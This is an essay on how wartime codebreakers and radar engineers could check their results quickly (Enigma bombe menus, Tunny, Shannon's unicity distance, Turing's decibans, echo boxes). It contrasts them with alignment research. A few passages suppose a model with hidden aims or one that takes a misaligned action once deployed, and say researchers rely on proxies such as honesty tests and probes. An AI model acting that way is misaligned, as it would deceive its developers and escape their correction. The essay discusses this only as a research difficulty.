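# Verifiable success in wartime codebreaking and radar compared with alignment research

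## Wartime recruits and the question of checkable results

In the Second World War, Britain and the United States recruited mathematicians, classicists, linguists and physicists from universities to read enemy ciphers and to detect aircraft and ships by radio. Few of them had studied these problems before, but some did useful work within months. One explanation is that a codebreaker or radar engineer could soon find out, with little room for argument, whether an attempt had succeeded. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, may offer no such check. If so, the wartime record is a poor guide to how quickly outsiders would become useful in that field.

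A cipher turns a readable message into apparent nonsense by a rule that depends on a secret setting, the key. The intended recipient knows the key and reverses the rule, but a codebreaker must work out the key from the nonsense alone. Enigma, the German forces' main cipher machine, looked something like a typewriter. When the operator pressed a letter, a bulb lit up under a different one. Each press also turned wheels inside the machine, which changed the wiring, so pressing the same letter repeatedly gave different letters. Copeland, in *Enigma*, puts the number of ways to set up a three-wheel machine at more than a thousand million million. Operators looked up the day's setting in printed tables, and without it even someone with a captured machine could not read their messages.

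A radar transmitter sends out a short pulse of radio waves, and a receiver picks up the small part that an aircraft or ship reflects. The distance to the target is half the delay multiplied by the speed of radio waves, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second has come from 150 kilometres away. Microwaves, which are very short radio waves, allow an antenna small enough to fit in an aircraft, but in 1940 American engineers had no source of them with enough power. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history of the period, a British mission brought one to the United States that September, the cavity magnetron.

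Alignment research faces a different kind of difficulty because developers train a modern AI model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and they must then find out what the training produced. Alignment researchers design training methods and tests, and they look inside models for signs of dishonesty or hidden aims. Above all, they want to know how a model will act once it can cause serious harm and people have given it the opportunity.

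### Who the recruits were

Britain began recruiting its wartime codebreakers before the war. The Government Code and Cypher School, which moved to Bletchley Park in 1939, was a small office under Alastair Denniston, a veteran of the Admiralty's codebreaking room in the First World War. Copeland writes that during 1937 and 1938 Denniston secretly recruited, mostly at Oxford and Cambridge, for an "emergency list" of "men of the Professor type". Old colleagues who had returned to university posts picked out candidates, whom Denniston trained in short courses. About thirty people, many of them from the list, assembled at Bletchley in the days after war broke out, including the Cambridge logician Alan Turing.

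According to Smith (2018) in *'Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs'*, the recruiters wanted a First-class degree, steady nerves, youth (they judged one applicant of 33 too old) and a recommendation from somebody they already trusted. The subject of the degree mattered less. Denniston thought a mathematical mind was probably the best fit, but several of his ablest staff were classicists. None of these qualities showed that a recruit could break ciphers, so the recruiters found out whether they had chosen well only when the recruit started work.

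Dates for a few recruits show how long they took to succeed. John Herivel, a Cambridge mathematician, arrived in late January 1940 and joined Hut 6, the section that worked on German army and air force Enigma. According to Churchill College, Cambridge's *Cambridge Alumni*, his idea for attacking the machine first worked around 10 May, about three and a half months after he arrived. David Rees, who was just starting postgraduate work when Bletchley recruited him, is generally credited with making that break using Herivel's method. Joan Clarke arrived in June 1940, the year she took her degree, and became deputy head of the naval Enigma section in 1944. Stuart Milner-Barry, who had read classics and philosophy, was running Hut 6 by March 1944. Because a college chose these people to commemorate, their records are good evidence of how fast a newcomer could succeed, but not of how many never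 did.

The agency's staff grew enormously during the war, but most of them were not codebreakers. History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018) gives 130 people in 1939 and nearly 10,000 at the end of the war. Smith's *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (2021) puts the starting figure at about 200 and the total by December 1944 at over 10,000, including staff at stations elsewhere. For Bletchley Park alone, it gives 8,955 in January 1945. The armed services supplied 5,599 of those 8,955, and women made up about three quarters of the agency. Many of them operated machines. A single bombe, the electromechanical device that Turing and his colleague Gordon Welchman designed to attack Enigma, needed ten operators to run around the clock, and by 1945 the agency had some 200 bombes. Managers ran the machine rooms like factories. Any claim that outsiders quickly mastered a difficult new field therefore rests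 on the much smaller group who attacked the ciphers themselves.

The American radar effort started later and grew about as fast. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in the autumn of 1940 under Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester who had spent fifteen years on the photoelectric effect before he turned to nuclear physics. *Lee Alvin DuBridge* (Greenstein, 1997) reports that the laboratory hired its first staff quickly, including a dozen nuclear physicists. Much of the recruiting took place at a nuclear physics conference that MIT was hosting, and by December the new staff were testing a primitive set on a roof. Their first project, a radar for intercepting aircraft, took three months to design and build, and fitting it to the Black Widow fighter took another year. The American Institute of Physics counts 30 physicists at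 the start and almost 3,900 people by late 1945. Greenstein puts the staff at 4,000, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory puts it at 3,500.

These recruits were also closer to radar than the label "nuclear physicist" suggests. DuBridge's team at Rochester had built a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, and equipped it with high-power vacuum-tube oscillators. Many of the laboratory's early staff knew high-frequency electronics from similar accelerators. DuBridge himself claimed never to have understood the laboratory's more complex circuits, but his job was to run it.

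### The argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the explanation looks like this:

1. Newcomers to wartime codebreaking and radar got results that came quickly and that they could trust.
2. Such results help people learn faster, and they let managers see early who is good at the work.
3. Alignment researchers do not get such results on the questions that matter most to them.
4. A rush of outside talent into alignment would therefore become productive more slowly than the wartime recruits did.

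This conclusion is only about speed. It is weaker than the claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, that hiring geniuses from other fields will not produce great alignment work. Someone who accepts all four lines can still think outsiders are worth hiring, as long as nobody expects much from them in the first year.

The wartime facts alone do not show that checkable results explain the recruits' success, because much else changed at the same time. Denniston's staff could have recognised a correct Enigma key in 1937 as readily as in 1940. Yet Smith recounts that the agency had virtually no success against the German military machine before the war and had largely given up by 1939, so being able to check an answer was not enough. Polish codebreakers, who had already broken Enigma, shared their methods five weeks before the war began. Bletchley also gained more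 mathematicians (the agency had been recruiting them since at least 1929) and, after some bitter internal battles, the money for bombes. The British magnetron gave the radar recruits a head start too.

So checkable results were not enough to make newcomers productive. The argument still holds if the same people, building on the same earlier work, would have taken longer without them. This seems likely to me on general grounds, but we have no comparison that would test it.

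### Describing a check

The words "quick" and "trustworthy" are too vague for comparing codebreaking, radar and alignment research, and a result can easily be one without being the other.

Suppose a roofer has mended a leak, and the owner of the house wants to know whether the roof will keep out rain during a storm. The roofer cannot produce a storm, so she runs a hose over the tiles for ten minutes and then checks the ceiling underneath. A dry ceiling is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the property the owner cares about. Whether the roof keeps out a storm is the *ground truth*, which the hose test is supposed to reveal and which the owner will eventually learn independently of the test.

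Three properties of the check matter. *Validity* is how strongly passing the check implies that the work has succeeded. The hose does only fairly well here, since its water runs down the tiles and can miss a gap that wind would drive rain into. *Feedback delay* is the time between an attempt and a result that shows whether it worked, which is ten minutes with the hose and perhaps several months if the roofer waits for bad weather. The *harm from a failed attempt* determines whether one can simply try again. If the repair fails under the hose, the roofer finds a damp patch and can redo the work, but if it fails in a storm, the owner may lose the bedroom ceiling.

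A check can do well on one of these and badly on another. A glance at the roof from the street is quick and free, but it reveals almost nothing. A storm is the most valid test, but it comes late and may be ruinous. Storms also give an apprentice few chances to learn. An apprentice with a hose can try several repairs in an afternoon, while one who has to wait for storms may see two or three results a year.

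For much of their work, wartime codebreakers and radar engineers could run tests nearly as good as real use. A codebreaker who tried a wrong key got more nonsense and lost some time. A radar engineer could ask a pilot to fly a known course and check whether the set picked up the aircraft.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp task*, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A *fuzzy task* has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it, for example when deciding what a paper's findings imply. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they are using. Fuzzy tasks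 become a problem when human judgement about them is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research has many tasks of this kind.

They write about AI agents doing alignment research, and they make no claim about human recruits. But they expect undetected errors on these tasks whether people or machines do the work, so their description of the field is relevant to human newcomers too. They contrast alignment research with research on AI capabilities, where people train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. For alignment, the equivalent signal would be whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, but nobody can safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. Researchers therefore rely on proxies such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models.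 They must then make a fuzzy judgement about how much the results imply about the model they are worried about.

Other sciences get by with fuzzy judgements because later work exposes the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. The field dropped it only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The world could safely wait for that correction, but an over-optimistic verdict on an AI system could lead a developer to release it before anyone caught the error. On this account, a long feedback delay is a smaller problem for alignment than the harm a failed attempt could do, and that harm rules out the most valid test.

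Plenty of alignment research still produces results that can be checked. A newcomer who writes code for an experiment finds out the same day whether it runs, and one who tries to prove a theorem can check the proof. Neither check shows whether the experiment or theorem has any bearing on how a more capable model will behave. A recruit could get better very quickly at these tasks and still receive almost no correction on their judgement of which ones are worth doing.

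## How a codebreaker knows that a solution is right

When a message is long enough, readable text is good evidence that the key is correct, because wrong keys almost never produce it. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how long the message must be.

### Why wrong keys give nonsense

English is *redundant*, meaning that a reader can often predict part of a text from the rest. The u after a q adds no information, and most sentences stay legible without their vowels. Shannon put the redundancy of ordinary English at about 0.7 decimal digits per letter, so each extra letter makes a random string about five times less likely to pass as English (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Only about one random ten-letter string in ten million passes.

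In Shannon's simplified model, deciphering with a wrong key is like drawing a string of letters at random. The number of wrong keys that give sensible text by luck is then roughly the number of keys multiplied by the proportion of strings that make sense. For a short message this product is large, so the codebreaker has many rival readings. Every further letter divides it by about five, until it drops well below one and only the true key is left. The crossover comes at a length of about

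H(K) / D

letters, which Shannon named the *unicity distance*. H(K) measures the size of the key: if all keys are equally likely, it is the logarithm of their number. D is the redundancy per letter, in the same units.

Shannon demonstrated this with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. He chose his text by putting a pencil down at random in a book. It landed inside the word "increases", so the text began "creases to". He then used tables of how often letters and groups of letters occur in English to calculate the probability of each of the 26 readings as he included more of the message. After three letters, the four readings below were the serious candidates.

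| Reading | After 3 letters | After 4 letters | After 5 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAS (correct) | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1 |
| PERNF | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0 |
| LANJB | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| TIVRJ | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

At three letters, the correct reading is the least likely of the four, all of which could be pieces of English words (TIV, for instance, occurs in "active"). At four letters, two readings are left, and the wrong one, PERN, is still more likely because it could come from "supernatural". The fifth letter is enough to identify the correct reading. A codebreaker who had stopped at four letters and taken the more likely reading would have chosen the wrong key.

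The plain formula underestimates the unicity distance here. The logarithm of 26 is 1.4, and dividing by 0.7 gives only two letters. The estimate is too low because the first letters of a text carry less than the full redundancy, since a letter with no neighbours could be almost anything.

For a cipher with more keys, a different correction matters more. In simple substitution, the sender replaces each letter using a jumbled alphabet, which can be arranged in 26! ways, or about 4 × 10^26. The logarithm of that number is 26.6, so the formula gives 38 letters. (The summary at the front of Shannon's paper gives about 30, but only because it mistakenly puts the logarithm at "about 20".) Shannon's more careful figure is about 27, because a short message does not use the whole key. If a message contains no J or Z, two keys that differ only in how they treat J and Z give the same reading and should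 not count as competing solutions. Shannon therefore counted how many different letters typical passages of each length contain, and used only that part of the key. A passage of 27 letters might contain 15 different ones. The number of ways to choose substitutes for 15 letters has a logarithm of 19, and 19 divided by 0.7 is 27.

Experience with real messages matched this estimate. Shannon reports that a cryptogram of 30 letters nearly always has a single solution, while for one of 20 letters it is usually easy to find several.

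He drew a rule from this for judging an alleged solution. The solution is trustworthy if the proposed key makes sense of much more text than the unicity distance, and "highly suspicious" if the text is about as long as that distance or shorter. His examples of suspicious solutions include the messages that enthusiasts claimed Francis Bacon had hidden in Shakespeare's plays. In such cases the text was so short, or the method of extracting the message so complicated, that the analyst might have read the solution into it. A complicated method, like a large key, gives the analyst more free choices, and each choice is another chance of producing sense by luck.

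In the extreme case, where the key is random and as long as the message, a codebreaker has no way to check a solution. The number of possible keys grows as fast as the number of possible texts, and every text of that length remains as likely as it was before anyone intercepted the message.

The unicity distance also does not measure how hard the correct solution is to find. Shannon points out that two ciphers with the same number of keys can take very different amounts of work to solve. Carter, in *The Turing Bombe*, counts about 1.6 × 10^20 ways of setting up the Enigma machine. If German military text was as redundant as ordinary English, that gives a unicity distance of about 29 letters, so a message of a few lines was enough to confirm a key. But nobody could have found the key by trying them all.

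### Weighing evidence before the text is readable

Codebreakers often had to judge one part of a key before they could read anything. Alan Turing's method for doing this survives in a wartime paper. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, builds it on what he calls the factor principle, better known as Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

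The ratio in brackets is the factor. Turing explains it with a man who has died, and the theory that he died of heart failure. One man in five dies that way, so the odds start at 1 to 4. Turing then supposes that we learn three things about the man. (He says that his figures are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".)

| Evidence | Share among heart-failure deaths | Share among other deaths | Factor | Decibans |
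|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10 |

If the three facts are independent, the factors multiply. A real problem might involve thousands of factors, so Turing took logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. His unit was the *deciban*, named after the town of Banbury. Ten decibans multiply the odds of a theory by ten, and one deciban multiplies them by about 1.26. The evidence adds up to 18.1 decibans. Starting odds of 1 to 4 are worth minus 6 decibans, so the total is 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1 that the man died of heart failure.

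Turing applied the same arithmetic to the Vigenère cipher, which uses several Caesar shifts in rotation. Once a codebreaker knows how many shifts there are, he can write the message in columns so that each column has a single shift. Turing tried one shift on a column of nine letters and got C, Q, W, S, S, S, O, A and V. These letters are not adjacent in the message, so they cannot spell a word, but some are much more common in English than others. He looked up their scores, in half-decibans, in a table. The three S's together added 17, O added 5 and A added 7. C and W subtracted 5 each, V subtracted 10 and the rare Q subtracted 26. The total was minus 17, or minus 8.5 decibans, which made that shift about seven times less likely than before.

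A codebreaker could quickly repeat this for all 26 shifts and see which scored best. In problems like this one, a good guess at part of a key scored visibly better than a bad one even while the message was still unreadable, so codebreakers could get feedback before they had a full solution.

### One attempt on Enigma

An attack on Enigma used several checks, starting with the quick, rough ones. The standard army and air force machine had three turning wheels, or rotors, chosen from a set of five. The operator could choose and order them in 60 ways, and the three rotors together had 17,576 positions. A plugboard on the front swapped ten pairs of letters before the current entered the rotors and again after it came out. Carter counts about 150 million million ways to wire the plugboard, so codebreakers needed a method that avoided trying them.

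Codebreakers began with a *crib*, a guess at the German text of part of an Enigma message. Operators made this easier by repeating themselves. *The US 6812 Bombe Report 1944* (1945), by the US Army's 6812th Signal Security Detachment, mentions one operator in North Africa who regularly sent "Quiet night" and another in Czechoslovakia who reported "Wine barrels on hand". The first check took seconds. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so if any letter of the crib lined up with the same letter in the intercepted message, the guess was wrong or in the wrong place.

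Turing (1999) works through an example in *Turing's Treatise on Enigma*, a manual he wrote at Bletchley. He sets the crib KEINE ZUSAETZE ZUM VORBERIQT, "no additions to the preliminary report" (the Q stands for CH), against 25 letters of cipher. A plain I stands opposite a cipher E at the third position, and a plain E stands opposite a cipher I at the tenth. Enigma was reversible, so the machine exchanged E and I at both positions. This made a loop from E to I at position 3 and back to E at position 10. A codebreaker drew all such links between letters as a diagram called the *menu*.

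A loop allowed a test of the rotors without any knowledge of the plugboard. Turing shows the reasoning on his example, with the rotors correctly placed:

- Suppose the plugboard swaps E with X. At position 3 the rotors turn X into H, so the plugboard must swap I with H. At position 10 they turn H into I, so the plugboard must swap E with I. It cannot swap E with both X and I, so the supposition is false.
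- Suppose instead that the plugboard swaps E with L. At position 3 the rotors turn L into S, and at position 10 they turn S back into L. There is no contradiction.

Turing's best idea was to keep making deductions after reaching a contradiction. If assuming that E's partner is X implies that it is I, then I is false too, and the codebreaker can follow the deductions from I around all the loops of the menu. With the rotors in the right place, a good menu leads from one false partner for E to the other 24 but never to L, the only one left. With the rotors in the wrong place, the deductions usually reach all 26 letters. If they do, E has no possible partner and the position must be wrong.

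Operators wired the bombe according to the menu, and current spread through the circuit to every partner that followed from the starting assumption. The machine moved on to the next rotor position if all 26 wires became live, and stopped if any stayed dead. Testing one rotor order took about 20 minutes.

Many stops were false, because a wrong position sometimes left a wire dead by chance. The number of false stops depended mainly on how many loops there were. Turing reasoned that with no loops, all 26^4 combinations of the 17,576 rotor positions and 26 possible partners would survive, and that each loop would cut that number by a factor of 26. Three loops should therefore leave about 26 false stops per rotor order. Weinbaum, in *Action This Day*, tested this estimate on a simulated bombe and got about 30. With a single loop he got about 17,000, so the machine stopped at almost every position.

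This was a serious problem with the first bombe, which reached Bletchley in March 1940. According to Tony Sale's Codes and Ciphers, in *Virtual Wartime Bletchley Park*, most of the early menus had too few loops, and the results were discouraging. Gordon Welchman then added the diagonal board, a set of wires based on the fact that if the plugboard swaps B with G, it also swaps G with B. The extra connections carried current to more wires and so ruled out more wrong positions, even on menus with one loop or none. Carter writes that a typical wartime menu was expected to give about four false stops for each rotor order. A run through all 60 orders would produce about 240 false stops and, if the crib was right, one true stop.

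Each stop went to a checker, who had a device much like an Enigma without its plugboard. A stop supplied a rotor order, a rotor position and the plugboard partner of one letter. The checker used these to work round the menu and find the partners of the other letters. For example, if both A and V needed G as a partner, the stop was false. Stops that survived went to Hut 6, where codebreakers completed the key. Someone then set up a machine with the whole key, typed in the intercepted message and looked for German.

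Decrypting the rest of the message was the decisive step, because nobody had guessed that text. The crib also came out correctly at a true stop, but that proved little, since the codebreaker had looked for settings that would produce it. An operator could send up to 250 letters before he had to change the starting position, so there was often far more new text than the unicity distance required. Other messages sent with the same daily key provided further confirmation.

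A run with no true stop was harder to interpret. The crib might be wrong, the middle rotor might have moved partway through it and spoiled the menu, or the bombe might have a fault. For his 25-letter example, Turing listed five stretches where the rotor could have moved, and each needed a separate assumption. The 6812th tested for a fault when a rotor order gave no good stop. The operator disconnected one link of the menu to make the machine stop anyway, and the checker then confirmed that the stop failed at exactly the missing link, as it should if everything else was working.

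So a failed run did not always show the codebreakers which of their assumptions to change. (Nor did any of these checks show whether Germany was reading British ciphers.)

### The first break into Tunny

Everything so far assumes that the codebreakers know how the machine works. In 1941 they met an unfamiliar one. German army headquarters had begun to send messages by enciphered teleprinter, and Bletchley named the traffic Tunny. *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (Good, Michie and Timms, 2015), written as an internal history in 1945, tells the story.

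A teleprinter sends each character as five on-or-off signals. The Tunny machine generated a stream of key characters and added one to each character of the message, signal by signal. Two matching signals gave "off", and two different signals gave "on". Adding the same key again removes it, so the receiver needed only an identical machine with the same starting position.

This arrangement is weak when an operator sends two messages from the same starting position. A codebreaker can then add the two intercepted texts together, which cancels out the key and leaves the sum of two German messages. The codebreaker guesses a few words of one message, subtracts them from the sum and sees within minutes whether German appears in the other. In one early pair, a guess at an opening group of letters and symbols produced the beginning of SPRUCHNUMMER, "serial number", in the second message.

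Even a correct answer could be ambiguous. Suppose the codebreaker has separated the sum into two passages of good German. The sum is the same whichever passage belongs to which message, so there are two possible keys, and the readable text does not show which is real. The codebreaker could find out by following both messages to the end of the shorter one, since the German that stopped there had to belong to it. But in the early pairs the codebreakers recovered only disconnected fragments, and they faced the same choice with each one. The ambiguity hardly mattered to anyone who wanted only to read the messages, but it mattered a great deal at Bletchley because the key was the main clue to the machine's design.

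On 30 August 1941 a German operator sent two very long messages with the same starting position. They were the same message, typed twice by hand with different spacing, misspellings and corrections. The two versions gradually drifted more than a hundred letters out of step. This made the pair unusually easy to read, because the codebreakers could use the version that was further ahead to predict the other. They reached the end of the shorter message, which removed the ambiguity, and recovered 3,976 letters of key with only a few in doubt.

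Bletchley's Research Section spent the rest of 1941 trying to work out what sort of machine could have produced this key. They concentrated on the idea that each of the five streams of signals was the sum of two or more patterns that repeated at short, regular intervals. The idea was wrong, and they made no progress with the key for months. Their one solid finding came from the twelve letters that operators sent to indicate the starting position. In any given month, J and two other letters never appeared in the twelfth place, which left 23 possible letters and suggested a wheel with 23 positions.

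In late January 1942 the researchers noticed, "almost accidentally", that stretches of the first stream tended to recur at multiples of 41 places. They wrote the stream out in rows of 41 and separated it into two parts, one from a wheel that repeated every 41 steps and the other from a wheel of 43 positions that sometimes moved and sometimes stayed still. The earlier idea had not included this irregular movement.

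More confirmations followed quickly. The other four streams separated in the same way, each into a regular wheel and an irregular one. The regular wheel of the fifth stream had 23 positions, as the indicator letters had suggested. The five irregular wheels all seemed to move and pause together, and the researchers traced this movement to two more wheels, of 37 and 61 positions. That made twelve wheels, one for each indicator letter. Nobody had seen the machine, but so many independent pieces of evidence agreed that there was little doubt the solution was right.

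The check on this work was therefore as decisive as the one on an Enigma key, but it took about five months to arrive. For most of that time the researchers had nothing like Turing's scores to show whether they were getting closer. A nearly right idea could produce as little as a hopeless one, so a month without results did not prove an idea wrong. The claim that wartime newcomers got quick results is true of people looking for the daily key of a machine their colleagues already understood, but those who had to work out the machine itself could wait months for any sign of success. The Tunny researchers succeeded partly by luck.

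### When the type of cipher is unknown

In theory, not knowing the type of cipher should make little difference. Shannon suggests treating the type as one more part of the key. If a message is equally likely to be in any of three types of cipher, with similar numbers of keys, H(K) rises by the logarithm of 3, or about 0.5. The codebreaker then needs less than one extra letter of text to be sure of the answer.

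This works only if the right type is among the three. Turing knew this, and wrote that probability is most useful when the codebreaker already understands the cipher and needs only the key. In his example, a codebreaker has only three messages from a new kind of traffic, and all three have V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th. He guesses that the chance of a cipher having such a rule is about 1 in 5 million. The chance of the same coincidence in three random messages is about 1 in 309 million, so the odds favour the rule by about 60 to 1. He then warns that the argument is partly fallacious, because it allows for only two explanations. The pair VG might instead be fixed for that day alone, or be the usual substitute for a common pair such as TH. A codebreaker can use the arithmetic to rank the theories already proposed, but not to discover that the right one is missing. The Tunny researchers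 were in this position in the autumn of 1941.

The codebreakers did better when the Germans changed the machine in March 1943. The first sign of the change was that they could no longer use the usual method to separate pairs of messages that should have shared a key. They had already read other messages from that month, so they expected the wheel patterns to be the same. One of the unreadable messages was about 6,000 letters long, which was enough to find the positions of the regular wheels by statistics alone. After they removed the effect of those wheels, one passage was full of repeated letters. They guessed that the operator had held down a single key on the keyboard, tested the guess against the known patterns of the irregular wheels and found complete agreement.

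They could then read both messages of a pair and compare them. The wheels had started in the same positions but had moved differently, and whenever the movements differed, the German text two letters earlier also differed. The new device made the wheels' movement depend on the message itself. As in 1941, the researchers had no description of the mechanism, but now they understood the rest of the machine and could test an idea about the one part that had changed.

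## How radar performance was measured

Unlike the Tunny researchers, radar engineers seldom had to wait for signs of progress. Even a poor set could detect an aircraft at some distance, and that distance increased as the set improved, so engineers could see whether a change had helped long before the set was good enough to use.

To measure how far away a radar set could detect an aircraft, testers needed one whose position they already knew. A pilot flew an agreed course at an agreed height and time. Operators on the ground reported each echo as it appeared, with its range and direction if the set could measure them. The testers then compared these reports with the aircraft's true position, known from the agreed course, the pilot's log or an observer who could see the aircraft. The comparison gave the set's maximum range, the size of its errors, and any stretches of the course where the operators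 had lost the target.

### The first trials

Britain's first trial was cruder than this. In January 1935 the Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the radio department of the National Physical Laboratory, whether radio waves could damage an aircraft. According to the UK Solar System Data Centre's *1935*, he quickly showed that they could not and suggested using them to detect aircraft instead. The ministry's scientific advisers wanted £10,000 for the work. According to Purbeck Radar, Hugh Dowding, who controlled the money, was interested but insisted on a simple practical demonstration first.

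Watson-Watt and his colleague Arnold Wilkins had no suitable transmitter, so they used the BBC's short-wave station at Daventry, in Northamptonshire. It sent out a continuous 10-kilowatt beam with a wavelength of 49 metres, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*. On the night of 25 February, Wilkins and a driver put up two antennas in a farmer's field a few miles away. The direct signal from the transmitter would have swamped any reflection. Physics Today's *First field test of radar* (2015) explains that they connected the antennas so that this signal cancelled out but signals from other directions did not.

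IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015) describes the next morning. Flight Lieutenant R. S. Blucke was to arrive in a Heyford bomber, fire a signal light, fly along the beam at 6,000 feet, turn at a marker and come back while descending to about 1,000 feet. On his first pass he flew well east of the agreed course, and nothing appeared on the screen. On the second he came closer, and the trace moved in what Wilkins called a "rhythmic beating", as it did again on the third. As the bomber moved, its reflection alternately reinforced and opposed what was left of the direct signal, completing one cycle each time the length of the reflected path changed by 49 metres.

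In a simple tally, the first pass would count as a miss, even though the pilot was in the wrong place. The observers knew where he was, so they could allow for this. Knowing his position also made the later passes convincing, because the observers could tell that the trace moved when the bomber was near.

Wilkins and Watson-Watt estimated that they had followed the aircraft over about eight miles. Their apparatus could not measure distance because it used a continuous wave, which has no beginning or end to time. The apparatus would have been useless to a fighter pilot, but the test answered Dowding's question, and he released the money. Turning the idea into air defence was harder. R. Hanbury Brown, who worked under Watson-Watt as a young man, later described the first attempt to demonstrate radar for directing fighters, in 1936, as "almost disastrous".

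By the time the Radiation Laboratory opened at MIT, radar sets sent pulses. Each lasted perhaps a millionth of a second, according to *Radar*, an official American report of 1945. On 4 January 1941, less than eight weeks after their first group meeting, the laboratory's physicists switched on a ten-centimetre set on a roof at MIT, with one antenna to transmit and another to receive. Within minutes they saw echoes from the Boston skyline across the river. Buildings make good first targets because they don't move, and the time an echo should take to arrive can be calculated from a map.

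An aircraft had no room for two such antennas. Using just one required a switch that protected the delicate receiver from the outgoing pulse, then let in the faint echo a few microseconds later. The team had a workable switch by 10 January, and Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) says they first tracked aircraft with a single antenna in February. In March they flew the set and detected another aircraft from the air. On a whim, the crew also tried it on ships and submarines and detected both. On 27 March it detected surfaced submarines at three miles.

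Each of these trials dealt with one new difficulty and produced a result the same day. If a trial failed, the team lost only some flying time and could go up again. These were excellent conditions for physicists who had never built a radar to learn how.

### Losing range without noticing

A radar set could deteriorate after passing its trial. *BuShips Electron* (Bureau of Ships, 1946), the US Navy's magazine for radio technicians, warned that a radar left unchecked would probably lose 15 to 20 decibels of performance over time, and that even the most experienced technician would probably not notice without test equipment.

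The decibel scale is logarithmic, like Turing's deciban scale, so a loss of 15 decibels is a factor of about 32. A radar wave spreads out on its way to an aircraft, and its reflection spreads out again on the way back. Each journey weakens the signal in proportion to the square of the distance, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power. If a set needs an echo 32 times stronger than before, its range shrinks by a factor of about 2.4, the fourth root of 32. An aircraft that should be detected at 30 miles does not appear until it is within 13 miles.

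Crews could easily miss a loss of radar performance if they tested their sets on large ships. In the Navy's experiments, a set that had lost 15 decibels still detected a cruiser at 84% of its proper range, or 100,800 yards instead of 120,000. A crew might easily blame the difference on atmospheric conditions, which also affect range. A cruiser was a real target at a known distance, but detecting one was a poor guide to whether the radar would detect an aircraft in time.

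The Navy used an echo box, a metal cavity that kept ringing after each radar pulse. The ringing showed on the radar screen until it faded below the receiver's own noise. It lasted longer with a stronger transmitter or a more sensitive receiver, so a technician could test the radar by comparing the ringing time with the figure in the manual, without needing an aircraft or a ship as a target. A meter on the box measured the transmitter's power separately. If the ringing was short but the power was normal, the fault was probably in the receiver. Codebreakers seldom had such a clear indication of where to look when a bombe run failed.

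The echo box could also give a misleading reading. If a transmitter fault made each pulse too long, the ringing lasted longer too, and the radar would look exceptionally good to the technician.

### What counts as a detection

An operator had to judge whether a radar set had detected an aircraft. The receiver amplified random electrical noise along with any echo. On one common type of display, the noise looked like a strip of grass along the bottom of the screen, and a faint echo looked like a slightly taller blade. An operator who reported every tall blade would find more aircraft but would also send fighters out on more false alarms.

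Two numbers describe a radar operator's performance. When a target is present, the *hit rate* is the share of looks in which the operator reports it; when no target is present, the *false-alarm rate* is the share of looks in which the operator reports one anyway. A trial like Daventry's mainly measures the hit rate. Everyone in that field knew that a bomber was coming, and someone who expects an echo can accept a doubtful signal as one with little risk of being wrong. To measure false alarms properly, a trial needs to include some looks at an empty sky, mixed in so that the operator does not know which they are.

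Suppose the height of the trace varies from look to look along a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Noise alone averages 0, an echo raises the average to 2, and the standard deviation is 1 in both cases. The operator reports a target whenever the trace rises above a threshold. The two curves overlap, so no threshold catches every echo and excludes all the noise. The table shows what happens over 10,000 looks if a target is present in one look in a hundred.

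| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Targets reported (of 100) | False alarms (in 9,900 empty looks) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 84 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 16 | 13 | 54% |

At the lowest threshold, the operator finds most of the targets, but about 19 in 20 alarms are false. Empty looks are so much more common than targets that even if only a small fraction of them trigger alarms, those false alarms outnumber the hits. At a threshold of 2, most alarms are still false and the operator misses half the targets.

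Turing's factor principle gives the same answer. At a threshold of 2, an alarm is 22 times as likely when a target is present (50% against 2.3%). The odds of a target start at 1 to 99, so after one alarm they are 22 to 99, or a probability of 18%. A second alarm on the next look multiplies the odds by 22 again and raises the probability to 83%. Waiting for a second alarm misses more targets, however, because a real target produces two in a row only a quarter of the time. The calculation assumes that the two looks are independent. If a rock or a patch of rough sea caused the first alarm, it will probably cause the second.

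The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold in this example is about 3.3. At that threshold the operator misses nine targets in ten and does barely better than if he never reported anything. If missing a bomber is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1. An engineer can measure how good the set is, but somebody else has to decide how many wasted flights to accept to avoid missing one bomber.

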